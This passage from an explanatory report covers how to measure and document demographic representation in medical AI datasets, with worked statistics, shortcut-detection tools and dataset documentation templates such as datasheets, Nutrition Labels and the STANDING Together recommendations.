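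The ratio also doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so three patients in a dataset of 100 give the same ratio, 0.25, as 360 in 12,000. The limits of 0.8 and 1.2 come from convention, not from evidence about when models start to fail. Whitney and colleagues call for research on what different values of the ratio mean for adequate representation.

### The Jensen–Shannon distance

The ratio produces one number per group. Whitney and colleagues wanted a single number for a whole characteristic, such as race or age, so that they could follow MIDRC as new hospitals contributed scans. They chose the Jensen–Shannon distance (JSD), which compares each population with the average of the two:

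JSD = √( ½ Σ S(x) log₂[S(x)/M(x)] + ½ Σ T(x) log₂[T(x)/M(x)] )

S(x) is the share of category x in the dataset, T(x) is its share in the reference population, M(x) is the average of the two, and Σ means the sum over all categories. The result is 0 if the dataset and the reference population have identical shares and 1 if they have no category in common. The calculation for the invented dataset uses two categories.

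| | S | T | M | S log₂(S/M) | T log₂(T/M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.075 | −0.0397 | 0.0814 |
| Everyone else | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.925 | 0.0665 | −0.0633 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0268 | 0.0181 |

The average of 0.0268 and 0.0181 is about 0.022, and the square root of that is 0.15. This seems small when a group has only a quarter of the patients it should have. No accepted threshold separates a good distance from a bad one, so the measure is most useful for following one collection over time or for comparing several collections with the same reference.

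The distance does not show which group is underrepresented. If two groups each form 12% of the target population, a dataset with 3% from the first and 21% from the second has the same distance as one with the shares reversed. Readers need the underlying percentages to see, for example, that Black patients made up a substantially larger share of the MIDRC collection than of the American population.

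Small groups barely affect the distance. If a group that forms 1% of the target population is completely absent from a dataset, and everyone else is in one category, the distance is only 0.07. It can be even smaller depending on how the software handles empty categories, which should be checked before using the measure to look for missing groups. Whitney and colleagues describe summing only over categories that are non-zero in both comparison groups. Applied literally to the dataset and the reference population, that rule would skip the absent group and give a distance of 0.004.

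Missing values also distort the distance. Race was unknown for about 10% of MIDRC's patients but more than 30% of the CDC's cases. If "unknown" counts as a category, two populations with 10% and 30% unknowns but otherwise identical racial mixes are 0.22 apart. That distance is larger than the one between the invented dataset and its target population, even though no racial group is underrepresented. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that unreported race and ethnicity affected their comparisons.

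They regard the two measures as complementary, which seems right. The distance is convenient for a collection that grows every month, and MIDRC's free tool, REACT, calculates it over time. The ratios are more useful to a developer choosing data for a particular model, because they show which groups to recruit.

### Is the group large enough to test?

A group can have a ratio of 1 and still be too small to test whether a model works for it. The number of patients with the disease matters most for measuring sensitivity, and at 5% prevalence only 18 of the 360 patients have it.

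Suppose a model detects 15 of the 18, a sensitivity of 83%. The usual textbook formula for a 95% confidence interval gives a range of 66% to 101%, which is impossible at the upper end. The Wilson interval avoids this problem and is a better choice for small groups:

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1−p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) ÷ ( 1 + z²/n )

In this formula, p is the observed sensitivity, n is the number of patients with the disease, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 15 out of 18, the interval is about 61% to 94%, so the model might miss as few as 6% of cases or as many as 39%. If the hospital requires a sensitivity of at least 85% in every group, this result is too imprecise to show whether the model meets that requirement.

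To plan a larger test, the developer can calculate the sample size from the precision needed. Estimating a sensitivity near 85% to within five percentage points takes about 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 0.05² = 196 patients with the disease. At 5% prevalence, the test would need about 3,900 patients from the group to include that many. The table shows how the interval narrows as the sample grows.

| Patients from the group | With the disease | Detected | 95% Wilson interval |
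|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 4 | 3 | 30% to 95% |
| 360 | 18 | 15 | 61% to 94% |
| 1,440 | 72 | 61 | 75% to 91% |
| 3,920 | 196 | 167 | 80% to 89% |

The first row is the most realistic. If the developers keep a fifth of the scans for testing, they will have only about 72 of the 360 patients and four of the 18 cases to test on. The third row corresponds to a dataset in proportion to the target population, with a ratio of 1. Even if all 1,440 patients are used for testing, the interval is 16 points wide. A proportional dataset would need almost 33,000 patients to include 3,920 from this group.

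Specificity is much easier to measure because most patients don't have the disease. With 342 healthy patients from the group and a specificity of 90%, the margin of error is only about three points. A report that gives only overall accuracy for the group can therefore look precise even though readers learn very little from it about missed disease.

The hospital can find the 196 cases more easily by searching its records for members of the group who have the disease, instead of collecting 3,920 consecutive patients. This sample can be used to measure sensitivity if the cases are typical, but not calibration, because selecting patients by disease makes the proportion of sick patients in the test set artificial.

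### Equal shares or population shares

Developers often depart from population shares on purpose. For *PatchChestCT*, a collection of 2,201 chest CT scans with marked abnormalities, the developers encouraged annotators to favour scans with visible abnormalities. They argue that a model learning to locate abnormalities needs examples that vary in size, shape and position, and that the data need not match the population's disease rates. *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices* accepts a balance of sick and healthy patients during development but says the final evaluation should reflect actual prevalence.

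Both arguments concern the balance between sick and healthy patients, but they also apply to patient groups. For training, the analysis by Rolf and colleagues supports giving small groups more than their population share. For testing, a developer wants enough patients from each group to measure the model's performance in that group, and also wants an overall figure that holds for the target population. Including equal numbers from each group helps with the group measurements but distorts the overall figure. If sensitivity is 83% in the invented group and 92% in everyone else, a test set with equal numbers from both gives an overall sensitivity of 87.5%. In the target population, where the group makes up 12%, it is 90.9%.

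Weighting solves most of this. The developer oversamples the small group and reports its result separately, then calculates overall sensitivity by multiplying each group's sensitivity by its share of the sick patients in the target population and adding the results. For the same number of scans, this makes the overall estimate somewhat less precise, but it is usually worthwhile because the small group's estimate is the one that most needs precision.

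Cost is the stronger objection to requiring large numbers from every group. Batchelor and colleagues point out that measuring safety and effectiveness in all relevant subgroups would make a trial drastically larger, longer and more expensive. They recommend aiming for a ratio of at least 0.8, possibly with a minimum number of patients. Adding patients costs less when a model is trained on existing scans than it does in a trial, so the case for minimum numbers is stronger for these models.

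### Automated audits

Counting patients can miss a different kind of imbalance, in which the disease is associated with the camera, the clinic or the year. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a tool for finding such associations. G-AUDIT extends *Data AUDIT* (2023), a method for medical images, to text and tables. A version of the paper had been public since March 2025 when ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* reported in July 2026 that researchers from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had published the tool in npj Digital Medicine.

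G-AUDIT calculates two numbers for every recorded attribute, such as age or image size. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label, calculated as MI(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute A is known. Detectability is how well a model can predict the attribute from the image, text or table itself. To measure it, the researchers divide the data into parts, train a model on all parts but one to predict the attribute, and apply it to the remaining part. They repeat this until every record has a prediction, and then calculate how much the predictions reveal about the true values.

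The tool scores each attribute on how easily a model could detect it and how much it would help the model guess the diagnosis. An attribute that scores high on both is a possible shortcut. Drenkow and colleagues first tested the tool on ISIC 2019, a public dataset of 25,331 skin images, where the task was to separate malignant from benign lesions.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
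| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three riskiest attributes are not characteristics of the patient. Image size probably indicates which camera or clinic produced the image, and some clinics see far more cancer than others. The original size was still detectable after the researchers resized every image to the same dimensions.

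In the second dataset, annotators had checked 5,201 passages from Johns Hopkins medical notes for stigmatizing language about patients. In two of the three tasks, the clinical specialty was more informative about the label than the patient's race or sex. Race and sex still matter, because specialties differ in whom they treat. All the obstetrics patients were women, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

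The third was a table of 34,386 intensive care patients from MIMIC-III, a Boston database, and the task was to predict death. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature.

Because utility has no obvious clinical meaning, Drenkow and colleagues also estimated how much a shortcut could reduce a model's performance. They added an artificial marker to the data, linked it to the label as strongly as the real attribute was, and trained a model, then reversed the link in the test data. In the skin and intensive care data, the AUC fell by up to about 0.2. This is a worst case, since the marker is perfectly detectable and associations rarely reverse completely in real hospitals.

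The tool does not measure representation. In the invented dataset, 5% of patients have the disease both inside and outside the group, so group membership has a utility of zero. It would be zero whether the group had 36 patients or 3,600. Likewise, the utility of zero for skin colour in ISIC 2019 is not evidence that the dataset has enough images of dark skin. The analysis also covers only recorded attributes, and it excluded images with any attribute missing. An attribute with high scores can be a legitimate sign of disease, so Drenkow and colleagues leave it to clinical experts to judge whether it is.

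AEquity, the method that compared possible labels in the healthcare cost data, comes closer to showing whether a group needs more patients. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) base it on learning curves, which track how a model improves as its training data grow. According to TechTarget's *New AI method mitigates bias in health datasets*, developers can use the result to guide the collection of new data or the relabelling of existing data. A count of patients is still necessary, because a learning curve for a group requires some patients from that group.

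### Categories that differ by country

All these measures assume that the dataset and the reference use the same categories. Matching categories takes some care even within the United States. Whitney and colleagues analysed race and ethnicity both separately and combined. In the combined version, which follows federal guidance, a Black Hispanic patient counts as Hispanic, but in the version by race, the same patient counts as Black. An auditor who takes the dataset's figures from one version and the reference's from the other will get a wrong ratio even if every record is correct.

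Racial categories used in one country may not exist in another. Batchelor and colleagues report that most European countries, apart from the United Kingdom and Ireland, classify people by ethnicity, country of birth, ancestry or language instead of race. Health researchers there rarely collect data on race or ethnicity, largely because of privacy and anti-discrimination law. A dataset that pools patients from American and German hospitals therefore has no single meaningful ratio for Black patients.

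One solution is to compare each country's patients with that country's own census categories, which at least identifies groups that are underrepresented locally. Another is to use very broad categories. *Twenty years of participation of racialised groups in type 2 diabetes randomised clinical trials* sorts participants into white and racialised, and compares each trial with people who have diabetes in the countries where it recruited. This makes trials comparable, but a trial with many South Asian and no Black participants could have a perfect ratio. Age, sex and place of care are easier to compare across borders, so an international audit can begin with them.

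### Privacy and small counts

An audit has more reason to report a group's size when the group is small, but doing so is also more likely to identify someone. Bahiru and colleagues measure this risk as 1 divided by the number of patients who share the same characteristics. If four patients in a dataset have the same age, sex and ethnicity, someone who knows those facts about one of them has a one in four chance of picking the right record. The average risk was 0.08 in a dataset of more than 100,000 hospital stays of people with diabetes and 0.25 in a heart disease dataset of 303 patients. Both datasets had at least one patient with a unique combination of characteristics.

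Data holders often respond by withholding small numbers. Bohn, Gilbert and colleagues, who built an online tool for choosing comparison groups in drug studies, leave out any group of fewer than 1,000 patients and mask characteristics that occur in less than 1% of patients. They do this partly to protect privacy and partly because small samples give unreliable results. Under the same rule, the 360 patients in the invented dataset would disappear from the published tables, and a reader could not tell whether the group was small or absent.

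Hiding a single number is often pointless, because a reader can recover it by subtracting the others from the total. To prevent this, the hospital has to hide a second number or merge categories, which removes more information. It is better to publish a range, such as "fewer than 10 patients with the disease". This protects individuals reasonably well, and a developer who needs 196 can still see that the dataset is too small.

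## What dataset documentation asks and which gaps it reveals

Someone deciding whether to apply for access to a dataset, or whether to buy a model trained on it, usually has only the documentation and can't count the patients in the records. Some facts are also missing from the records, such as why a hospital left out a group of patients or who decided which ethnic category a patient belonged to. The people who assemble a dataset (its curators) can report both the counts and these facts in a dataset card. Since 2018, several teams have written templates listing what curators should include.

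### Four templates

Heinke, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset documentation for responsible AI*, traced where the main templates came from and how they are built.

| Template | First version | Developers | Inspiration | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | 2018 | Researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere | Datasheets for electronic components | 56 questions in 7 sections |
| Dataset Nutrition Label | 2018 | Data Nutrition Project, a non-profit group | Food labels | 51 questions, with the answers shown on an interactive web page |
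| Healthsheet | 2022 | Google Research | The datasheet | 83 questions in 11 sections |
| Data Card | 2022 | Google Research | Model cards and the datasheet | 15 themes, each with several fields |

Manufacturers of electronic components supply a datasheet with each part, giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) proposed the same practice for machine-learning data. Its questions cover everything from the reasons for creating a dataset to its maintenance after release. The paper recommends that creators read all the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change the plan.

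"Datasheets for Datasets" includes the question "Is the sample representative of the larger set (e.g., geographic coverage)?" Dataset creators have to explain either how they checked that it is or why it isn't. An honest answer might reveal that a hospital released only the scans from its newest machine. But the "larger set" is the collection the sample came from, such as a hospital's archive, not the target population.

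Another question is "Does the dataset identify any subpopulations (e.g., by age, gender)?" If it does, the creators describe how they identified each group and how many records it has. For DRISHTI-GS, the glaucoma dataset whose public files lack usable demographic data, the answer would be no. A developer reading that answer would know that the files cannot be used to measure subgroup performance.

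The Dataset Nutrition Label is a shorter read than the datasheet. Its designers showed a first version, built in 2018, to people who work with data, who said they usually evaluate a dataset with a particular use in mind. *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2022) therefore describes a version in which the reader selects an intended use and sees the alerts that apply to it. The colour of an alert shows whether the problem has a known remedy. A separate pane holds longer answers, many to questions taken from the datasheet.

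The label's overview also has a row of badges, which the Data Nutrition Project's *The Dataset Nutrition Label* explains. One badge, "Information about Subpopulations", can be only yes or no. A "no" is a useful warning, but a "yes" is much less informative, because a dataset of 10,000 men and one woman would get a "yes" as long as the files recorded sex. One advantage of the label over the other templates is that its authors must state who they are, how well they know the dataset and whom they consulted.

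*Healthsheet* (Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues, 2022) adapted the datasheet to medicine after interviews with 21 experts, then tried it on three public datasets containing hospital records, clinical trial data and smartphone measurements. The interviewees worried most about unclear descriptions of the data, subjective labels and the criteria for including patients. One pointed out that researchers can define a heart attack by a blood test or by symptoms, and that such choices can exclude women and people from ethnic minorities. Clinicians tended to raise inclusion criteria and the calibration of devices, while machine-learning researchers raised the composition of the data and changes between versions, so a template designed by either group alone would probably have missed something.

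According to Heinke and colleagues, only the Healthsheet covers the study's inclusion criteria, the countries where staff collected the data, and the languages they used with participants. If a Healthsheet lists only English, patients who speak no English probably could not take part. The data files would rarely show this, since few datasets have a column for language.

The Data Card gives the most detail about the data themselves, including statistics for each field. If the lowest age is 18, for example, the dataset has no children. According to *Automatic transparency evaluation for open knowledge extraction systems*, the Data Card also includes known correlations. For a set of chest X-rays, this entry might state that most patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, which would warn developers that a model is likely to use the drain as a shortcut.

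### How the STANDING Together recommendations came about

A template provides a structure but does not settle what counts as adequate information about patients, a question that STANDING Together addressed. The project was originally funded to work on bias related to race and ethnicity, but the team widened its scope because other characteristics also affect health and their importance varies by country. Alderman and colleagues recommend using their list alongside the datasheet and the Healthsheet, from which they drew many of its items.

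The team reviewed existing standards, surveyed specialists and drafted 30 recommendations. It then used the Delphi method, in which a panel votes and comments on a draft over several rounds and the organisers revise it between rounds. All 194 panel members, from 25 countries, completed the first online round in autumn 2022, 106 completed the second and 71 completed the third, which concerned a single late proposal. On average across the rounds, about 31% were computer or data scientists, 21% were health professionals and 16% were members of the public. Between rounds, the team tried the draft on datasets for COVID-19, heart failure and breast imaging. In June 2023, 26 people met in Birmingham for two days to debate and vote on 32 items, and they kept 29.

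In the online survey, the organisers would drop an item only if at least 75% of voters wanted to exclude it, and this never happened. At the meeting, an item needed 70% of the votes to stay. Alderman and colleagues concede that people filling in a long survey may accept most items without much thought, and that working mainly online and in English kept some people out. The process is good evidence that many kinds of specialists and patients find the recommendations reasonable, but it did not test whether models become safer when curators follow them.

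### What curators should document

Eighteen of the recommendations are for curators. Eight of these bear most directly on representation and on errors that differ between groups.

| Subject | What curators should state | What an honest answer might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Which groups are present, how the curators defined them, and which expected groups are missing and why | A trial has few people with impaired mobility because they struggled to attend appointments |
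| Categories | Who reported each characteristic, whether anyone merged categories, and the proportions of "unknown", "other" and "prefer not to say" | Staff guessed patients' ethnicity |
| Groups at risk | Which groups face worse health for social or structural reasons | The hospital serves many refugees |
| Sampling and merging | How the curators chose records and combined sources | Only large urban hospitals contributed |
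| Missing data | How much is missing, why, and whether this differs between groups | Poorer patients have fewer test results because they could not afford to travel |
| Measurement | Which errors may differ between groups | Oxygen readings are too high in people with dark skin |
| Exclusion | How the collection process may have shut people out | The questionnaire existed in one language |
| Labels | Who created the labels, how, and which are at high risk of bias | The label for medical need is really healthcare cost |

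The other ten cover the dataset's plain-language summary, identity, purpose and origin, changes over time, general limitations, alterations to the data, ethics, patient involvement and any earlier assessments of bias. The item on alterations includes artificial data, so a curator who adds generated images of dark skin to fill a gap should disclose them so that a developer does not mistake them for images of real patients.

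Alderman and colleagues chose not to list characteristics that every card must cover, since a characteristic such as caste can affect health in some countries and be irrelevant in others. The recommendations can therefore be used almost anywhere, but curators choose which groups to include and may overlook the same people in the card as they did in the data.

The item on groups also calls only for a summary, and "women and men aged 18 to 94 from several ethnic backgrounds" might satisfy it. But a developer using the invented hospital dataset of 12,000 scans would need to know that the small group has 360 patients, that 18 of them have the disease and that 1,200 other patients have no recorded group. Another item encourages curators to supply these characteristics for each patient, so that users can count for themselves. Where this could identify or endanger someone, curators should give totals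 instead. In some countries, for example, a person can go to prison for their sexual orientation.

Heinke and colleagues found that no existing template covers all 18 items on the STANDING Together list, so a curator who wants to follow the full list has to add to whichever template they use.

### Missing information as a limitation

Alderman and colleagues want readers to treat an honest account of a dataset's faults as a strength and the lack of one as a limitation. For example, a developer might be choosing between two sets of skin images. According to the first set's card, only 40 of its 5,000 patients have dark skin. The second set has no card. Under this principle, the second is the riskier choice even though nobody has reported a problem with it, because it might have 1,000 patients with dark skin or none, and the developer cannot plan for either.

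The principle also protects honest curators. If people avoided datasets with disclosed gaps but not those with undisclosed ones, curators would have a reason to stay silent. The recommendations therefore allow for items that a curator cannot fulfil, provided that the card explains why and marks the item as a source of uncertainty. Curators who are unsure whether a limitation matters should disclose it.

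The weakness of the transparency principle is that a curator can write "not recorded" many times and still satisfy it. This is better than not mentioning the gaps, because developers know what to look for elsewhere, but it adds no information about the patients. The principle also depends on journals, buyers and regulators treating missing information as a risk. Alderman and colleagues let such organisations decide whether to make the recommendations compulsory.

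### What developers should do with the information

The remaining 11 recommendations are for people who use datasets to build or test models. They begin with a request that every dataset used for a model come with documentation of the kind described above. If commercial secrecy prevents a developer from sharing the data, a summary is still valuable.

Before testing, developers should name the groups that might be at risk from the model, drawing on research, clinical experts and people with relevant experience. They should check whether the data represent those groups and the target population, and state where they don't. They should then report the model's performance in each group with a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval. If the data include nobody from a group, they have to say so, so that readers don't overlook a group missing from the results. They should also look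 for poor performance in groups they hadn't thought of, including patients listed as "unknown" or "other".

Several items cover choices that a buyer could not otherwise see. Developers should report whether they used a characteristic such as race as an input or a label, and whether they used a proxy for what they wanted to measure. They should also disclose any adjustment meant to change results for particular groups, such as a different cut-off. Alderman and colleagues neither endorse nor reject such adjustments, because researchers are still studying whether they are valid.

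Developers also compare the purpose of each dataset with the purpose of the model, report its limitations and review any earlier assessments. The last recommendation requires them to treat uncertain or uneven performance as a clinical risk and to plan how to monitor and reduce it. For example, a developer who finds only 18 sick patients from a group could commit to checking every missed case in that group during the first year of use. The recommendations do not set a minimum number of patients or a minimum accuracy, so a developer can follow all 11 and still release a model that works badly for some patients, though buyers would know about the problem.

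### A label for 400,000 skin images

In *Improving dataset transparency in dermatologic Artificial Intelligence using a dataset nutrition label*, Li, Taylor and colleagues (2025) describe completing a Nutrition Label for SLICE-3D, a dataset of more than 400,000 skin lesion images. Software cropped these images from full-body photographs taken at seven dermatology centres. The dataset was the basis for a 2024 International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) competition with more than 13,000 entrants, so any gap in it could affect many models.

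The team answered about 60 questions in an online form, using the dataset's published description, the competition website and correspondence with the curators. Two dermatologists who also do AI research reviewed the draft. The finished label marks each risk as green (safe), yellow (risky) or grey (unknown).

According to the label, the dataset does not record skin tone, has far more benign lesions than malignant ones and excludes rare diagnoses such as Merkel cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. The images are also less sharp than those from a modern smartphone. The label recommends the data for building tools that sort ordinary photographs by urgency, but cautions against using them for rare types of lesion or for models meant for people with darker skin.

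Someone with only the dataset files could see that no column gives skin tone, and could count the malignant lesions. They would find no Merkel cell carcinomas, but could not tell whether the organisers had removed them or had never photographed one. The advice about which patients a model should not be used on came from people who knew how skin models had failed before, and is not in the files.

The label cannot give the number of patients with dark skin because the dataset lacks that information. It shows that the size of the gap cannot be measured from the records. One way to learn more is to estimate skin tone from the images. *Colorimeter-Supervised Skin Tone Estimation from Dermatoscopic Images for Fairness Auditing* (2026) trained models to do this, using dermatologists' in-person assessments and readings from an instrument that measures colour. It tested the models on 64 people with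 a balanced range of skin tones, then applied them to two public datasets, including the one from ISIC's 2020 competition.

That older dataset also has a Nutrition Label, and Li and colleagues compare the two. The 2020 images come from a dermatoscope, so a model trained on them suits a specialist who uses one. The SLICE-3D images are closer to what a patient might photograph at home. Because both labels follow the same format, a developer can see this difference in a few minutes without downloading either dataset. Making a label takes much longer, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it involves judgement, so two teams might produce different Nutrition Labels for the same dataset.

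### A diabetes dataset without sex or race

AI-READI is an American study of type 2 diabetes funded by Bridge2AI, a programme of the US National Institutes of Health. The study's own team chose to write a Healthsheet for it. A separate datasheet, Bridge2AI's *Flagship Dataset of Type 2 Diabetes from the AI-READI Project* (2024), covers a release with 1,067 participants. The release leaves out participants' sex, race, ethnicity and medication, according to the datasheet's opening description.

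The study recruits participants with unusual attention to race and sex. It plans to enrol 4,000 people in Seattle, San Diego and Birmingham, Alabama, with 1,000 each from white, Black, Hispanic and Asian backgrounds and equal numbers of women and men, according to UW Newsroom's *Flagship AI-ready dataset released in type 2 diabetes study*. If the first 1,067 participants followed this plan, each background would have about 267 people, but a developer who has only the released files cannot check this. Without the documentation, the developer might also conclude that the study never collected data on sex or race.

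The plan also calls for equal numbers of people in four groups: no diabetes, prediabetes, diabetes treated without insulin, and diabetes treated with insulin. Only a quarter of participants would therefore have neither diabetes nor prediabetes, a smaller share than in the general population. A model trained on the data would therefore need recalibrating before anyone used it for screening.

Removing sex and race from a dataset makes it harder to identify participants, but it also prevents anyone from testing a model separately on women or on Black patients. For such cases, the STANDING Together recommendations suggest publishing the totals for each group, which would be a sensible compromise. Controlled access is another. Bridge2AI's datasheet *AI READI (Claude Code Synthesized)* lists sex, race and ethnicity among the data available under stricter conditions and warns that early releases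 may be unbalanced. An AI coding tool drafted the datasheet, so anyone relying on these details should confirm them with the study team.

AI-READI also shows a small gap in the original datasheet. The datasheet's question about missing information excludes information removed on purpose, so a curator who removed sex and race could answer it correctly without mentioning either. Bridge2AI avoided this problem by disclosing the removal in the first paragraph.

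### Biases that users find after release

Curators write a card when they release a dataset, but other researchers may keep finding problems with it for years. *The Data Artifacts Glossary* (Gameiro, Woite and colleagues, 2025) proposes a public list of such problems, hosted on GitHub. Anyone can propose an entry, using a form if they don't write code. Other people comment, and appointed maintainers decide whether to accept it.

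The first glossary covers MIMIC-IV, a dataset with more than 70,000 intensive care patients from Boston. It has four categories:

- **Participants not missing at random.** Asian, Black and Hispanic patients were less likely than white patients to receive invasive ventilation, although they were about as ill. They are in the dataset, but a study limited to ventilated patients would include too few of them.
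- **Validity of data points.** Pulse oximeters more often missed low oxygen in Black and Hispanic patients.
- **Data not missing at random.** Staff measured blood glucose more often in some groups, including men and patients who spoke English well. Language barriers are one possible reason.
- **Miscellaneous.** This covers anything else, such as practices specific to one period or region.

A count of patients shows none of these problems, and researchers found the glucose and ventilation differences only when they analysed the records. An entry can also suggest what to do. For example, a developer who reads the entry on oximeters might use oxygen levels from arterial blood tests instead.

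The glossary's main weakness is that it depends on volunteers. Gameiro and colleagues filled the first version from published studies of MIMIC-IV, which has a very large number of users. A dataset from a small hospital in a poor country might attract two or three studies and no glossary entries, and a reader could easily assume that the dataset has no problems. The glossary is therefore most useful for the datasets that researchers already understand best.

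### Formats that software can search

A developer who wants heart failure data on patients over 75 cannot read thousands of cards. If every card stored the number of such patients in a standard field, a search engine could list the datasets that have at least 200 of them. Croissant, a standard format that lets software read descriptions of machine-learning datasets, already provides much of the technical basis for this. *CroissantMiner* (2026) reports that more than 700,000 datasets on sites such as Kaggle and Hugging Face have Croissant descriptions, and that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS requires them for new datasets.

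But software can search only for what the fields contain. *Measuring the Installed Base* (2026) compares Nordic health catalogues with HealthDCAT-AP, the European format for listing health datasets. The current version has eight compulsory fields for public and restricted data: access rights, the applicable law, an identifier, the responsible access body, the form in which the data are available, the health category, the theme and whether the data are structured. Non-public datasets need four more, including a contact and the data's origin. None of the 12 fields records the number of patients or their age, sex or ethnicity. A catalogue can therefore meet every requirement without helping users find data on a particular patient group.

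Keeping up with the format is also a problem. The European Commission's current version is Release 7, but a page left over from the format's old website still lists Release 5 as the valid version, and several software tools still point to that page.

Bridge2AI is trying to combine the datasheet's questions with fields that software can read. *Standards in the Preparation of Biomedical Research Metadata* (2025) reports that one of its teams found writing a Healthsheet laborious, although a second attempt would probably be quicker. Two other teams are working to generate Croissant descriptions automatically from information they already hold. The choice of fields affects what a search can find. Bridge2AI's structured version of the AI-READI datasheet, *D4D_-_AI-READI_FAIRHub_v3*, puts the sentence about the removal of sex and race in a free-text description, where a person will notice it but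 a search for datasets that record sex could not reliably filter on it.

Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because answering the questions makes dataset creators reflect on their choices. Their objection and the case for automation are both reasonable if software and people divide the work. Software is better than a researcher at counting patients by age and sex, and it can repeat the count for every new version. People need to record the circumstances that software can't detect, such as a clinic without wheelchair access or a translator who was available only on Tuesdays.

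### Description without a grade

A complete dataset card can still describe a poor dataset. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Datasheets Aren't Enough* that datasheets rely on open questions with no standard for judging the answers. Authors can respond vaguely, and conference reviewers often lack the time or guidance to object, so the documentation becomes a formality. Their alternative, DataRubrics, gives human reviewers or language models criteria for rating a dataset on ten aspects. They used it to rate 100 NeurIPS submissions by hand, then had language models rate papers from several other conferences.

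Gebru and colleagues did not intend the datasheet to grade or verify anything, and Alderman and colleagues likewise want a considered statement on each item instead of a tick. This makes sense in medicine, where a dataset's quality depends on its use. Scans from adults may be excellent for a model that will read adults' scans but worthless for a children's hospital, so no single grade could be right for both. Winata and colleagues agree that reviewers should judge a dataset by its purpose, but none of their ten aspects, which include originality, annotation and the range of languages, specifically covers whether the patients match a target population. Chicco and colleagues come closer with the Venus score, which condenses the datasheet's questions and adapts them to biomedical data, but a dataset with a representation gap can still score well.

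A more practical answer is to judge a dataset for a particular use, as the Nutrition Label does with its alerts. A hospital can do the same with any card that gives numbers. If the hospital has decided that it needs about 200 sick patients from each group to test a model, and the card lists 18 for one group, the dataset is inadequate for that test.

Documentation can also be vague. For example, "Our data come from a diverse population" is true of almost any city hospital. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) cites research showing that dataset and model documentation is often inconsistent, incomplete and without a clear purpose. Fields that accept only numbers would prevent vague answers about age, sex and disease, and the STANDING Together item on categories already calls for the exact proportion of unknowns. Explanations of why a group is missing will always need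 free text, and only a knowledgeable reader can judge their quality.

The hardest objection to answer is that curators may not know about a gap. Answering the documentation questions does uncover some gaps. Rostamzadeh and colleagues cite BookCorpus, a collection of books that companies used to train language models. Researchers who wrote a datasheet for it years after its release found that it contained thousands of duplicates and was heavily skewed towards certain genres. In a health dataset, duplicated patients could make a small group seem larger than it is. But the researchers found the duplicates by examining the data, and a curator who filled in the form from memory would have missed them.

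Curators might also hide a gap they know about. Chmielinski and colleagues note that someone could misuse a future version of their label to make a flawed dataset look respectable. Outside review helps, as when dermatologists checked the SLICE-3D label, but most templates do not require it.

### What a document can show

Curators can document their own decisions most reliably. They are less reliable about events that nobody recorded, and they cannot describe how a model that doesn't exist yet will behave.

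| Cause of error | What a good card can show | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The curators excluded a group | The rule and the reason for it | Whether a model works on that group anyway |
| A group is small | The number of patients, with and without the disease | How much accuracy the model loses |
| People never reached the clinic | Where the data came from and any known barriers to care | How many people are missing, from figures for the local population |
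| The label is a poor stand-in | The exact definition of the label | Whether it relates differently to illness in different groups |
| A device is less accurate for some patients | The device and any known fault | Faults that nobody has discovered, from comparison with a better test |
| Doctors missed disease in one group | Who made the diagnoses and how | The missed cases, from a second examination or later records |
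| The model uses a shortcut | Known associations, such as drains with collapsed lungs | Whether the model relies on them, from tests on patients without the association |
| The new hospital differs | The original hospitals, dates and equipment | Performance on the new hospital's own patients |

For the first two causes, a card may give a practitioner enough information to reject a dataset or look for more patients. For most of the others, it mainly helps the practitioner decide which test to run next.

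## How often health datasets are documented

A template can reveal a gap only if someone fills it in, and few people who release health datasets do. Heinke and colleagues looked for completed examples of the datasheet, the Nutrition Label, the Healthsheet, the Data Card and what they call Accountability Documentation. Google researchers designed the last of these as a set of three documents, modelled on the records software teams keep while building a product. Heinke and colleagues found 260 completed documents, 18 of which described health datasets.

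### Completed templates

| Template | Completed documents | For health datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | 176 | 11 |
| Data Card | 55 | 1 |
| Dataset Nutrition Label | 24 | 4 |
| Healthsheet | 2 | 2 |
| Accountability Documentation | 0 | 0 |

The separate counts add up to 257 instead of 260, a small discrepancy that doesn't affect the conclusion.

Researchers cite the templates far more often than they use them. Heinke and colleagues found 1,888 works that cite the datasheet paper and could analyse 1,332 of them. They used a program to find the 246 that mentioned datasheets at least twice, then read those. Only 64, less than 5% of the works analysed, contained or referred to a completed datasheet.

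The true number of completed documents is certainly higher. The team collected citations in March 2024 and searched GitHub in September 2024, so it missed later work, probably including the Nutrition Label for the SLICE-3D skin images. It kept only English-language journal articles from the citing works, although many machine-learning datasets first appear at conferences. It also left out the short cards on Hugging Face and had no access to companies' internal documents. But even several times 18 would be few, since Laws and colleagues found 254 datasets of breast images alone.

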